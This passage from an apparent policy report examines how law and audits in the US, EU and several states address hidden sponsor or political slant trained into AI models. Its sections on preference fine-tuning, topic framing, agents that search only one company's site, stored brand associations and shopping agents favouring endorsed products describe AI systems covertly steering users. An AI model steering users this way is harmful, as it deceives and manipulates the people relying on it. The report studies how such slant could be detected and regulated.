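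A partisan model could therefore satisfy the neutrality principle, but only if its partisanship were disclosed. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The order doesn't mention sponsors. A model that praised one brand with accurate facts would not clearly break either principle, although an agency could argue that it failed the demand for "objectivity".

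Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies which documents to request. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. The guidance has two levels:

- **Every vendor:** agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles.
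- **Where an agency wants more assurance:** it may ask about system prompts, content filters, and post-training work that affects how factual the answers are. It may also ask for the results and methods of bias tests, changes made to comply with foreign or state rules, and any fine-tuning by a reseller.

The compulsory documents probably wouldn't reveal preference training that favors a political party. A developer can accurately state in a model summary that it used human feedback without identifying who gave it. The optional questions come much closer to revealing such training, particularly those about bias tests and resellers' fine-tuning. But the list doesn't include rater guidelines, reward weights or the source of the preference pairs, and agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

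Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to change those contracts before extending them, but only where practicable. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it.

### Can a neutrality rule be neutral?

The main objection to such rules is that somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and a government that does so can impose its own view. The executive order gives this objection some support, because its only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. To comply, a vendor might train its model to avoid or play down ideas that many researchers use, which would give the model a political lean. Vought's guidance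 repeats the neutrality principle without the example, so its wording is more even-handed, but the order itself is unchanged.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) similarly objects to the FTC's proposal. It argues that the FTC would be judging which answers are accurate enough, and that this is a judgement about viewpoints, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. EFF also warns that vague terms would let officials informally pressure developers. A company that fears an investigation may change its model without being ordered to.

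Colorado and the FTC disagree about training a model to reduce discriminatory results. Colorado wants AI companies to avoid such results in areas such as hiring and lending, so it may see the training as removing a bias. The FTC suggests that the same training could be a deceptive distortion if users don't know about it, and that federal law may override the state's. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, traces the FTC's proposal to an executive order that told the agency to explain when federal law overrides such state laws, so the agency didn't begin with a neutral question about accuracy.

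Supporters can reply that the government, like any customer, may decide what it wants to buy. The executive order itself says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. According to Arnold & Porter, the likely defence of the FTC's proposal is that it targets misleading commercial statements and leaves editorial judgement alone. FDD's comment to the FTC, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

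This reply is convincing for rules against concealment. To enforce one, a regulator has to show that a company trained a model towards some goal and hid the fact, but doesn't have to decide whether the goal was good. The rule would apply equally to a model secretly trained to favour socialism or nationalism. The reply is much weaker when an official must decide which answer about race or taxation is accurate. Even researchers who try to write neutral training answers can shift a model's politics, as Graham and colleagues did.

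The objection still partly applies to a disclosure rule. EFF thinks the FTC's proposed disclaimers would make the constitutional problem worse, and Arnold & Porter expect companies to object to describing their models in terms the government has chosen. Requiring companies to keep the records and show them to an auditor in confidence would avoid some of this, because they wouldn't have to say anything to the public.

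### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Using such techniques to steer people in debt towards payday loans might meet that standard, but steering shoppers towards slightly worse headphones probably wouldn't, even if the developer hid the sponsorship well. According to the Act's introductory text, ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

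Its duties for general-purpose models are more useful here. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers their training methods, main design choices, the origin of their data and what they designed the model to optimise for. The last item closely matches the reward terms on the list of records. A developer that rewarded sales and left this out would break a specific duty, even if no one could prove harm. Regulators can request the documentation, but the public receives only a summary of the training content. Many developers of free, open-source models don't have to produce the documentation.

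Preference fine-tuning by a company other than the model's original developer can fall outside these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A run like InstructGPT's would use far less than that. A retailer or political party that fine-tuned an existing model with a few thousand preference pairs would not normally have to tell the regulator what its training rewarded.

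Consumer law may fill part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits paid promotion disguised as editorial content, and search results that don't disclose payment for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses. A sponsor who paid for training that moved its headphones up an assistant's list would plausibly be paying for ranking, and no one would have to prove significant harm. A developer that favoured its own products without payment would not obviously break the ranking rule.

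The EU has had separate rules on paid and campaign political messages since October 2025. They require a label and the sponsor's identity on advertising by or for a political actor, and on messages designed to influence a vote. If a party paid a developer to slant an assistant before an election, the rules might cover the slanted answers. But they are harder to apply to a small change in the probabilities of millions of answers than to a poster or a video. They also do not clearly cover a developer that, without payment and outside any campaign, trains a model to adopt the developer's own political views.

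### Influence that a label can't mark

Most of these rules depend on someone being able to point to the advertisement. Qiu and Mei argue that the most worrying influence can't be pinpointed in this way. They distinguish naming a product from framing a subject, directing the user's next action and gradually changing the user's preferences.

Framing can raise sales even if the model treats all brands fairly. Qiu and Mei split a product's chance of being recommended into two parts, which for the sponsor's headphones gives

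$$s=\sum_k q_k\,s_k$$

Here $s$ is the share of all answers that name the sponsor, $q_k$ is the share that suggest a solution of kind $k$, and $s_k$ is the share of those that name the sponsor. Suppose someone asks how to sleep on a long flight. The model suggests headphones in 40% of its answers and names the sponsor in 30% of those, so the sponsor appears in 12% of all answers. Training then raises the share that suggest headphones to 70%, and the model suggests earplugs and better seats less often. The sponsor now appears in 21% of all answers. A test that swapped brand names would miss this change, because the model's choice among headphones is the same as before.

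Actions can be even harder to see. An assistant that books travel may search one company's site and never open a rival's, so the rival's offers can't appear in the answer, even if the assistant fairly compares what it found. If the assistant also has long-term memory, a brand association stored there can affect conversations for months. Qiu and Mei note that it is unclear whether existing FTC guidance or the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, covers such gradual effects.

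One proposal is that anyone introducing commercial influence should enable outsiders to identify the intervention, estimate what would have happened without it, and contest it by opting out or reversing its effects. For preference fine-tuning, outsiders could identify the intervention from the reward records and estimate its effect by comparing the model with one trained without the commercial reward term. To let users opt out, the developer would have to offer them that second model. Maintaining both would be expensive, but users could then compare the two models' answers to the same question.

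The right remedy also depends on who is behind the influence. Qiu and Mei suggest disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for platforms that favour their own products, and better security against outsiders who manipulate the pages a model reads. A "Sponsored" label would not stop a retailer from planting flattering text on the web.

Labels may even push sellers towards less visible methods. Qiu and Mei cite an audit by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the shopping platform had endorsed. As more people let such agents buy for them, sellers would have a reason to seek endorsements instead of labelled ads. These proposals are still at the research stage, and no regulator has shown how to measure a change in someone's preferences without also collecting a lot of private information.

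### Do the audit measures of 2026 cover slant?

Several new measures give outsiders more access to AI companies, but most concern catastrophes. The most demanding state law is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). From 2028, it requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for a yearly independent audit, which similar laws in California and New York do not require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

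The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety policies. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects those policies must address, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from a company's own use of its models. The law firm Akerman cites helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction as an example of these risks. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* contrasts the law with the usual AI bills about bias or consumer disclosures. A company that accurately described its precautions against biological weapons could pass the audit even if it had trained its assistant to recommend a sponsor.

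SB 315 also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These protections would cover an engineer who discovered that a model was secretly rewarded for recommending headphones only if a court considered this a safety concern. That seems doubtful for ordinary products, though the case might be easier to make if a model were secretly trained to serve a politician.

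California's approach covers more subjects but leaves more undecided. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, so the register isn't limited to catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 813's organisations "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum.

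State law includes consumer protection, so a Californian assessment could in principle examine whether an assistant has a hidden sponsor. But rules about who may audit don't require anyone to audit for slant. Another statute would have to require such an audit, or customers would have to insist on one.

The national measures are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). External auditors could examine reward terms as part of a company's internal controls, but the accord, as outlined, does not commit them to look for commercial or political slant, and nobody can enforce it in court.

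Independent evaluators working inside AI companies might give outsiders the best view of such training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The proposal is part of a plan to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, so the evaluators would assess severe risks rather than advertising or politics. But they could have access to the training runs, the rejected versions and the staff who made the decisions, which outside testers lack. Asking them to also check what the training rewards besides good answers would take little work compared with setting up a separate audit.
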